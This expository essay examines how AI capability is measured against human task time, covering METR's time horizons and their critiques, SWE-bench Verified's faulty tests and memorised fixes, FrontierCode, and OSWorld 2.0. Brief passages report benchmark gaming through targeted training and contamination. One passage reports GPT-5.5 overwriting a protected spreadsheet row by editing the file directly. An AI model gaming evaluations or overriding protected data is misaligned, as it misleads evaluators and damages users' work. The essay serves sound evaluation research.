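The task-difficulty fit changes some horizons, but its estimated abilities almost reproduce METR's plot. Ability has no natural unit, so Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the scale to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, which gave an R² of 0.996. The rescaled abilities were closer to METR's horizons than the horizons from the task-difficulty fit were.

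With a straight line, the logarithm of a model's horizon is its ability divided by the slope. Assuming a straight line has little effect on the estimate of ability, because that estimate uses results on all the tasks, which range from seconds to 30 hours, and the flat stretch is only a small part of that range. The assumption causes errors mainly in the conversion from ability to minutes. In the invented example, an increase of 0.33 in ability moves the horizon from 3 minutes, the bottom of the flat stretch, to 30 minutes, but the same increase from 30 minutes moves it only to 44.

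METR's plot may therefore be better read as a chart of ability with approximate labels in minutes. The steady upward trend is not a result of fitting to the models' release dates, because none of the formulas uses them. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth that METR found.

### Five questions for any human measure

Nguyen and Fithian call METR's approach "capability anchoring". An evaluator estimates task difficulties and model abilities from results, works out how difficulty relates to some human measure, and then expresses each ability as the value of that measure at which the model has an even chance of success. The measure need not be time. For robots, they suggest, something else may work better. Their checklist asks:

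1. Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that solving them demonstrates the ability of interest?
2. Do one difficulty per task and one ability per model describe the results well, or would more numbers fit much better?
3. Does the human measure have an objective meaning that is relevant and the same for every task, and have evaluators measured it well?
4. Does the measure predict which tasks models will solve?
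5. Does an equal difference on the scale mean the same thing everywhere along it?

Their analysis covers prediction and equal differences, and assumes that the answers to the other questions are yes. Prediction and equal differences both fail over the flat stretch. Other work on METR's data tests some of those assumptions.

### Errors in human time

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or a researcher's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

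The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noisy task lengths would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a similar proportion. To estimate it, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is rough. When METR added as much error as the data probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. In a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

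ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time. If stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, their speed would make those tasks look too short, and METR would have understated progress. Witkin raises the opposite concern, that specialists would be much faster than baseliners on long tasks, in which case METR would have overstated progress. Resolving this requires data on which baseliners attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

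### The shape of the curve

METR's March note first describes a mistake in its fitting program. Until March 3, 2026, a penalty term made every success curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that an occasional slip on a trivial task would distort the curve less. Another averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length.

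For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%, but the estimates generally stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

Jonas Moss reaches the opposite conclusion about 80% horizons in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss argues that METR overstates them about tenfold because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a typical task of some length, but half the tasks are easier by 3 units of log-odds and half are harder by 3. The model succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, for an average of 58%. If its chance on the typical task were 50%, the average would also be 50%.

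METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, so the curve's shallow slope already reflects much of the variation between tasks. The objection would be decisive if the curve described a typical task, but as it is, a tenfold correction seems too large. The disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on any particular 80% horizon. Moss finds that the correction would shift forecasts by at most about a year, because it changes the level of the horizons rather than their growth.

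### Few tasks in the range that matters

In *How to game the METR plot*, Shash42 mainly objects that only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, the range the best models advanced through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed all six lasting two to four hours, which pulled its estimated horizon down to 59 minutes.

Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. Shash42 suspects Anthropic avoided training the model in cybersecurity because the skills are dangerous. There is no direct evidence for this, but if it is true, one difficulty rating per task is not enough, because the contests would have been harder for Claude than for an equally able model from a company with a different policy.

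Training can also lengthen the horizon. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and most of the tasks in the relevant range involved cybersecurity or machine learning. A company could collect similar problems and train on them, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon. Shash42 doesn't accuse any company of doing this to improve its METR results. But companies have commercial reasons to train on such work, which makes the horizon a poor guide to work they train on less.

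*How to game the METR plot* also argues that horizons add little information beyond a model's overall score. Using only the overall scores, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope, shash42 recovered the same exponential trend. This follows mathematically, because if all models attempt the same tasks and share one slope, a model's total score determines its estimated ability, whichever tasks it solved. The total would be misleading if a model solved the long tasks and failed the short ones, but models seldom do that on METR's tasks.

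The exponential trend doesn't come from METR's choice of curve, however. A METR employee replied that even a crude straight-line fit produces it, because models' scores have risen at a roughly steady rate on tasks whose lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks near that length and found a similar trend with wider uncertainty. One of the original paper's authors disagreed with parts of the post, but listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people misinterpret time horizons.

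### Whether length itself causes failure

A falling success curve suggests that agents fail long tasks because they are long. Toby Ord's half-life account, published in 2025, made this precise. An agent has a constant hazard if its chance of failing in the next minute of human time, given that it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals:

P(success) = 2^(−human time / half-life)

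The half-life is the 50% horizon. If it is two hours, the agent succeeds on 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 39 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's original paper it was only a quarter to a sixth, so the real success curves were shallower than a constant hazard predicts.

Ord has since changed position. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reviews later work that used a more general formula, the Weibull curve:

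P(success) = exp(−(human time / scale)^shape)

The hazard is constant when the shape is 1 and falls over time when the shape is below 1. Gus Hamilton estimated shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next.

Zhao shows that the curves don't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of eight hours, with a constant hazard in every task. In the first half-hour, 27% of runs fail. Of the runs that survive two hours, only 7% fail in the next half-hour. The hazard seems to fall because the surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks, although no task becomes safer as the agent works on it. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

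The problem remains no matter how precisely METR measures the curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve can come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. The 80% horizon was that short for 19 of the 20 models Zhao examined in METR's newer data.

Repeated runs help show whether a model finds some tasks harder than others. If a model has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Zhao used this to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the hazard during a task. The hazard then appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, the evidence was inconclusive for all ten.

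Even these results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous number by a listed number and adds another. Each chain had a short version with 24 steps and a long version with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments also found worse performance on the shared steps in the longer chains. In one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

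The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen. Asking Qwen for the second half separately, starting from the correct midpoint, brought its error rate back down. Length did cause failures here, partly by making it harder for the model to do steps it could otherwise do.

METR's data can't show whether the same happens in software work, because each task has only one length, so tasks that differ in length also differ in content. The answer matters when deciding whether to split up a project. If length causes the failures, splitting helps, provided someone can check the intermediate results. It helps less if long projects contain steps that the model can't do at all. Zhao recommends building tasks with the same opening steps and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

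### Whether any scale has equal steps

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. A better score may show that one model is more capable than another without showing how much more. A comment on *How to game the METR plot* makes the same argument with examples. A chess player with double the rating isn't twice as good at chess. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. A plot of scores would have shown a year of progress as a gain of about ten percentage points.

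The re-fit answers part of this objection, because it shows that equal multiples of human time correspond to roughly equal steps in model difficulty outside the flat stretch. But those steps are in log-odds of success on METR's tasks, and equal steps in log-odds need not be equally useful. For example, an agent that finds a proof once in a hundred attempts is valuable if a program can check the proofs, but an agent that gets 99 of every hundred salaries right may be too unreliable to run a payroll.

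## Software tickets sized by engineers

METR timed people on most of its tasks, while the human times in SWE-bench Verified are developers' estimates. The benchmark's 500 tickets are resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the request and the code as it was before the fix, but never sees the tests that accompanied the fix. It succeeds if its change passes those tests and doesn't break anything else.

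### Who sized the tickets

OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tickets drawn at random from the original SWE-bench. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Three of them reviewed each ticket, estimating how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it, and judging whether the request was clear and the tests were fair. OpenAI discarded a ticket if any of the three found a serious problem, which eliminated 68% of the tickets.

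OpenAI then kept as many tickets longer than an hour as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 tickets are that long, with 42 at one to four hours and three above four. Another 259 are between 15 minutes and an hour, and 196 are shorter.

The review removed long tickets much more often than short ones. The developers had estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 tickets, or roughly 380, would take more than an hour. If OpenAI kept every long ticket that passed the review, about 12% of the long tickets passed, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. The remaining long tickets are therefore unusually clear and well tested, so a model that solves them may do worse on ordinary long tickets.

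### Success in each time band

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results by time band for 88 entries, most of them for different models, up to September 2026. The table shows some of these entries, ordered from older to newer models, all run with the same simple agent program. It omits the band above four hours because that band has only three tickets.

| Model | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
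|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% |

For most models, the developers' estimates put the three bands in the right order. All 77 entries with an overall score below 88.7% did worse in each longer band. The estimates are less reliable for individual tickets. GPT-5 failed about 31 of the shortest tickets and solved 11 of those that take one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's success curve is flat, so a time horizon calculated from these results would be meaningless.

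The mix of short and long tickets can also change which model scores higher. Inkling Small solved 94% of the shortest tickets and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 84%, but on tickets of one to four hours, Inkling Small solved 43% and Sonnet 5 solved 76%. Inkling Small scores higher overall, 82.2% against 79.6%, because the benchmark has few long tickets.

Models largely agree on which tickets are hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fitted the Rasch formula to four-fifths of the results from 134 AI systems on all 500 tickets, then tested it on the rest. Given one success and one failure from the test results, the formula assigned the success a higher probability 94% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from the formula's estimates of each system's strength, but a single difficulty for each ticket evidently describes the results well.

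### Faulty tests and memorised fixes

Some tickets are hard because of their hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tickets that OpenAI's model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tickets.

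The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tickets, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. One ticket is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name which isn't in the request, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the request leaves out. For example, one original fix resolved three reports about a mathematical function. The ticket describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

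A faulty test can make a five-minute fix look as hard as a five-hour one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tickets contain errors. OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 tickets, or 16% of the benchmark, even though it left out every ticket that o3 solved reliably.

Contamination, by contrast, makes tickets look easier than they are. It occurs when a model's training data include the test problems or their solutions, which is hard to avoid with public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each ticket. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the request for some tickets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one ticket when given only its ID number.

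Contamination can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tickets that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't clearly specified in the request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

The latest scores show that faulty tickets can be solved. Claude Opus 5 leads the Vals AI results with 97%, so it failed only 15 tickets and must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A strong model might guess some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass tests written for that fix. The flat success curves of the newest models are therefore weak evidence that four-hour tickets have become as easy for them as 15-minute ones.

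OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tickets, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' success rate on the benchmark's 731 public tickets had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tickets are broken. Some are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers identified this as the problem in 9.4% of all 731 tickets, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

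### METR's trend on the same tickets

Errors in the time estimates can also distort trends. Kwa and colleagues repeated their time-horizon analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six models. They assigned each band of tickets a single human completion time: 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours or eight hours. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The table shows the horizons in minutes.

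| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The horizon of o1 is six times that of Claude 3 Opus on METR's tasks and 62 times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates for the easiest tickets are too short. They had contractors attempt four tickets estimated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tickets estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours.

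These timings are enough to explain the faster doubling. The assigned times differ by a factor of 31 between the two bands, or about five doublings, while the contractors' average times of 33 and 132 minutes differ by a factor of four, or two doublings. A model that progressed from the short tickets to the long ones would therefore seem to gain five doublings instead of two. Six tickets are too few to measure the error precisely, but the 70-day figure would be good evidence of faster progress only if the error were far smaller.

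The lowest horizons are also extrapolations. Claude 3 Opus and the GPT-4 version have horizons of about one minute, but no ticket has an assigned time below 3.9 minutes.

### Maintainers and newcomers

The developers' estimates may have been right for the engineer they had in mind, who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's contractors were new to it. A newcomer has to find the relevant code whether the fix is one line or fifty, so unfamiliarity probably adds proportionally more time to short tickets.

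METR's comparison on its own software tickets fits this explanation. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. On three tickets that took a maintainer five minutes, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long. On one that took a maintainer 20 minutes, a contractor took less than six times as long, but the work still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

The contractors' times also matched the models' results better. The three five-minute tickets took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Maintainers scored every attempt from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.85, 0.88 and 0 on them. It also scored 0 on the 20-minute ticket, which took a contractor 113 minutes. The maintainers' times were the same for the first three tickets, so they couldn't be used to predict that o1 would fail one of them.

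According to Kwa and colleagues, contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools or statistical methods, while the models knew these but had trouble keeping track of a large codebase. Better documentation of the tools might therefore help a newcomer finish a ticket much faster without making it easier for a model.

### Story points and freelance prices

Many teams size tickets in story points instead of hours. Points are relative, so a team gives a ticket two points if it looks about twice as large as a one-point ticket. Evaluators can use points to rank one team's tickets, but five points may mean a day's work in one team and a week's in another. Evaluators would have to convert points to hours before calculating a time horizon or combining tickets from several teams.

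Freelance prices put tickets from different clients on one scale. SWE-Lancer consists of 1,400 software tasks from the freelance website Upwork, with total payouts of more than $1 million. A task's price depends on its difficulty, but also on urgency, the client's budget and competition between freelancers.

Measuring success in money also gives expensive tasks more weight. Suppose an agent completes 90 tasks worth $100 each and fails 10 worth $5,000 each. It has succeeded on 90% of the tasks but earned only 15% of the money.

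### Passing the tests or getting the change accepted

Maintainers might refuse to merge a change (add it to the project's code) even if it passes every test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tickets. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written a change. Some also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%.

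After this adjustment, maintainers would still not merge about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke existing code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review.

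The stricter standard could shorten a time horizon a lot. With the human times that Kwa and colleagues assigned to the bands, GPT-5's success rate in the Vals AI results falls to 50% on tickets that take people about 50 minutes. If maintainers rejected half of GPT-5's passing changes in every band, it would succeed on 42% of the shortest tickets, and its time horizon would be under four minutes. METR didn't report rejections by band, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

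A stricter standard can also affect some models more than others. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tickets and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Acceptance by maintainers may also be improving more slowly than test scores, though the evidence for this is weaker. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

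METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 tickets, and found a wrongly rejected change on only one ticket. OpenAI's much higher count of faulty tests is compatible with this result because it measured something different. OpenAI looked at tickets that were hard for o3 and asked whether their tests could reject a correct fix, while METR asked whether the tests had actually rejected a correct fix written by an agent.

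FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, scores code changes against project maintainers' standards. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a change with any of these faults scores zero. The checks, some done by programs and the rest by language models, cover correctness, the agent's own tests, the scope of the change and code quality.

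In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the maintainer's criteria rule this out because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends its messages. Using the function for every line would take a programmer almost no extra time, so an estimate of human time would not reflect what made the task hard for the model.

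Opus 4.8 solved 89% of the tickets in SWE-bench Verified, but scored 52% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks and 13% on the hardest 50. Larger code changes don't explain all of the difficulty. Lu and colleagues report that agents find FrontierCode harder than another benchmark, DeepSWE, even though FrontierCode's fixes are smaller.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more emphasis on thoroughness than the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the agent should fix both. Each task also has more conditions that a change must meet. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions. The gap between the best and worst grew from 11 to 28 percentage points. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth, while the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83.

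The stricter criteria may not fully explain these changes, because Cognition also replaced the tasks with larger ones, whose reference fixes modify 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. Scoring the same AI-written code under both sets of criteria would show how much of SWE-2's fall comes from the criteria and how much from the larger tasks.

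## Mathematics, video and computer use

How long a task takes people predicts fairly well whether AI models succeed on METR's own tasks and on most software tickets, but nearly all of that evidence comes from programming. In July 2025, METR extended the analysis to other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which gives time horizons for benchmarks in contest mathematics, science questions, programming puzzles, computer use and driving, and explains why it gives none for questions about videos. METR mostly used published scores, found or estimated how long each benchmark's tasks take people, and fitted success curves to the results.

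### Where the human times came from

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times | Did success fall with human time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard | Yes, steeply |
| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | Estimate of how to divide up the exam time | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Two experts' estimates per question | For weaker models |
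| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | Barely |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One researcher's own attempts | Not tested |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer tasks | Length of human demonstrations | Not tested |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks | Not tested |
| Tesla's driving software | Driving | Distance, converted at assumed speeds | Not tested |

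Some of these times are very rough. Kwa timed himself on 28 MATH questions, getting 24 right, and based the LiveCodeBench figures on memories of practising similar puzzles for job interviews.

The time estimates for contest mathematics depend heavily on a correction for failed attempts. The AIME is an American exam with 15 questions and a three-hour limit. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the shortest and 24 for the longest. It then divided each time by the share of people who would answer correctly, to estimate the total time people would spend before one of them succeeded. METR put strong contestants' success rate at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. A 24-minute question with a 10% success rate therefore counts as four hours. METR did not make this correction for its own software tasks, and notes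 that this may make its software horizons look short compared with the others.

A single overall score can't determine both the horizon and the slope of a success curve. Where METR had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, it estimated both. Where it had only an overall score, as with OSWorld, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. At that slope, each doubling of the time a task takes people multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. METR considered a time horizon meaningless if most models had slopes below 0.25, at which a doubling multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.3.

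### Puzzles, exams and long videos

The models' success rate fell faster with human time on the programming puzzles than on any other set of tasks, including METR's own. The slopes for the puzzles and METR's tasks would match if hard puzzles took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, but by Kwa's rule of thumb they take five times as long. METR thinks a factor of 40 is unlikely and suspects that hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length. If so, the slope is steep partly because the puzzle setters also made the longer puzzles trickier.

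On GPQA Diamond, the time people needed to answer a question predicted the results of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, but hardly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most questions right. The newest models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified also vary little with human time. When a model solves almost everything, its few failures may come from faulty questions or odd mistakes, which have little to do with how long a task takes people.

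Video length was a poor predictor of accuracy even for models that made many errors. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, even though the model missed almost a fifth of the questions about the shortest videos. On another test, LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

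Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR checked whether the length of the relevant footage affected success. CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions, records how much of each video someone has to see to answer. METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on it and found that success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR's explanation is that a question about an hour of video usually takes no more steps to answer than a question about a minute of video.

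These results count against video length as a measure of difficulty, but they don't show how well human time would work. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question about it in two minutes, and METR found no data on how long people take. Price had a similar problem on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on low-priced and high-priced tasks. Evaluators who use a stand-in for human time also need to check how closely it tracks human time.

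The horizons METR calculated are out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were doubling at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

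METR was least sure about computer use. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it couldn't test whether longer tasks were harder for agents. OSWorld's developers had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined, so agents might have been failing because they clicked in the wrong place, regardless of the task's length.

### A benchmark of longer computer work

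*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests AI agents on longer computer tasks than the original OSWorld. The original tasks take people a median of two minutes, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 83.5% of a revised version. The new benchmark's 108 workflows take people a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent might have to file an expense claim, edit a video or rebuild a machine part from an engineering drawing, using ordinary desktop programs and copies of services such as email and online banking.

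Opus 4.8 had the best score in June, completing 20.6% of the workflows, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13%. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points, so it usually did a good part of the work before going wrong. A workflow averages about 27 checkpoints, and an agent must meet all of them to complete it. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would meet them all only about 25% of the time.

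The overall score is close to what we would predict from how long the tasks take people. If every task in the original OSWorld takes two minutes, a success rate of 83.5% gives a horizon of about 13 minutes, using METR's assumed slope of 0.6. The same curve predicts 15% success on tasks of 1.6 hours. This calculation ignores the spread of task lengths and the new benchmark's stricter scoring, but it suggests that task length is enough to explain the low score.

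Human time does less well at predicting which workflows agents complete. The table shows the share completed in each range.

| Human time | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

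The success rate hardly changes for workflows of up to about two hours, then drops sharply. With a slope of 0.6, going from 30 minutes to two hours would divide the odds of success by 3.3, but GPT-5.5's odds fell by a factor of only 1.6 between the shortest range and the 90-to-137-minute range. These percentages are based on very few workflows, however. GPT-5.5 completed six of the shortest 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 43%.

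### Short workflows that stay hard

XLANG Lab's researchers also compared human and model difficulty directly. They called a workflow hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the points, and easy if the models averaged more than 70%.

| Human time | Workflows | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes (easy for people) | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours (medium) | 61 | 57.4% |
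| Over 2 hours (hard for people) | 38 | 76.3% |

The workflow counts are the ones that fit the published percentages and add up to 108. Workflows that take people longer are more often hard for agents, as expected from METR's results. Surprisingly, only 11.1% of the workflows that were easy for people were also easy for agents.

The researchers attribute this mainly to moving screens and visual checks. An agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do and then clicks, and by then the screen may have changed. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts around the page. A person closes it almost without thinking, but an agent can identify the close button correctly and still click where it used to be, though Claude Opus 4.7 did get past the pop-up in one run. When editing images and video, a person sees at a glance whether an edit worked, while an agent has to judge it from a few still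 frames. When masking a spider in a video, Opus 4.7 missed part of the spider and covered some of the background.

Agents scored lowest when they had to find or keep track of information missing from the instructions. To file the expense claim, an agent must find the employee's details in an earlier report, match receipts against bank records, and revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through. In a purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request, and later messages change the budget and the approved suppliers. Opus 4.7 overlooked one colleague's approval. An office worker would probably treat such messages as part of the job, so they add little to the time a person needs, but an agent that stops checking its messages will fail the task.

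Agents also work differently from people, which further weakens the link between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for a model. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and direct changes to files instead of using the programs on screen. This avoids the problem of buttons that move but creates other risks. In the purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between code and the screen, and kept the spreadsheet intact. The same workflow can therefore be hard for two models for unrelated reasons. GPT-5.5 scored higher on tasks that require visual precision (51% of the points against 44%). Opus 4.7 scored higher where the agent should stop and ask the user a question (52% against 43%), although only six workflows test that.

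*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that the cross-table differs from what Kwa and colleagues found, and concludes that trends from software apply only partly to computer use. Agents did take more steps on workflows that took people longer, so human time predicted the number of steps better than it predicted success.

The data support a departure less firmly than that wording suggests. Only nine workflows were easy for people, so one workflow changes the share by 11 percentage points. If the true share of hard workflows were the same at both ends, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between 4 of 9 and 29 of 38 about 7% of the time. The human times are also estimates. Two annotators each chose a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the midpoints. If one chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other chose two to five hours, the workflow would count as 65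 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

How the benchmark's developers chose workflows probably also matters. They wanted long workflows and filtered ideas for complexity, so they were more likely to keep a 20-minute job if something other than its length made it difficult. A random sample of 20-minute office jobs would include many routine ones that agents might complete easily. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox applies here in a milder form, because the sample contains few tasks that are easy for both people and machines.

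### Ranking open problems by age and fame

Human completion time can't measure the difficulty of open problems in mathematics, because nobody has solved them. People instead judge a problem's difficulty by how long it has been open or how famous it is.

A conjecture's age is a weak guide to how much work remains to prove it. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. This is the constant hazard from Ord's account of AI agents, applied to mathematicians. If it holds, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be proved in the next century as one proposed yesterday. AI Impacts warns that the sample is biased, since people may forget conjectures that were proved quickly.

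A problem can also stay open because hardly anyone has tried it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. For some, mathematicians had published the solution years before, but no one had noticed. If a model solves a forgotten problem that no person had recorded solving, any specialist might still have been able to solve it in a week.

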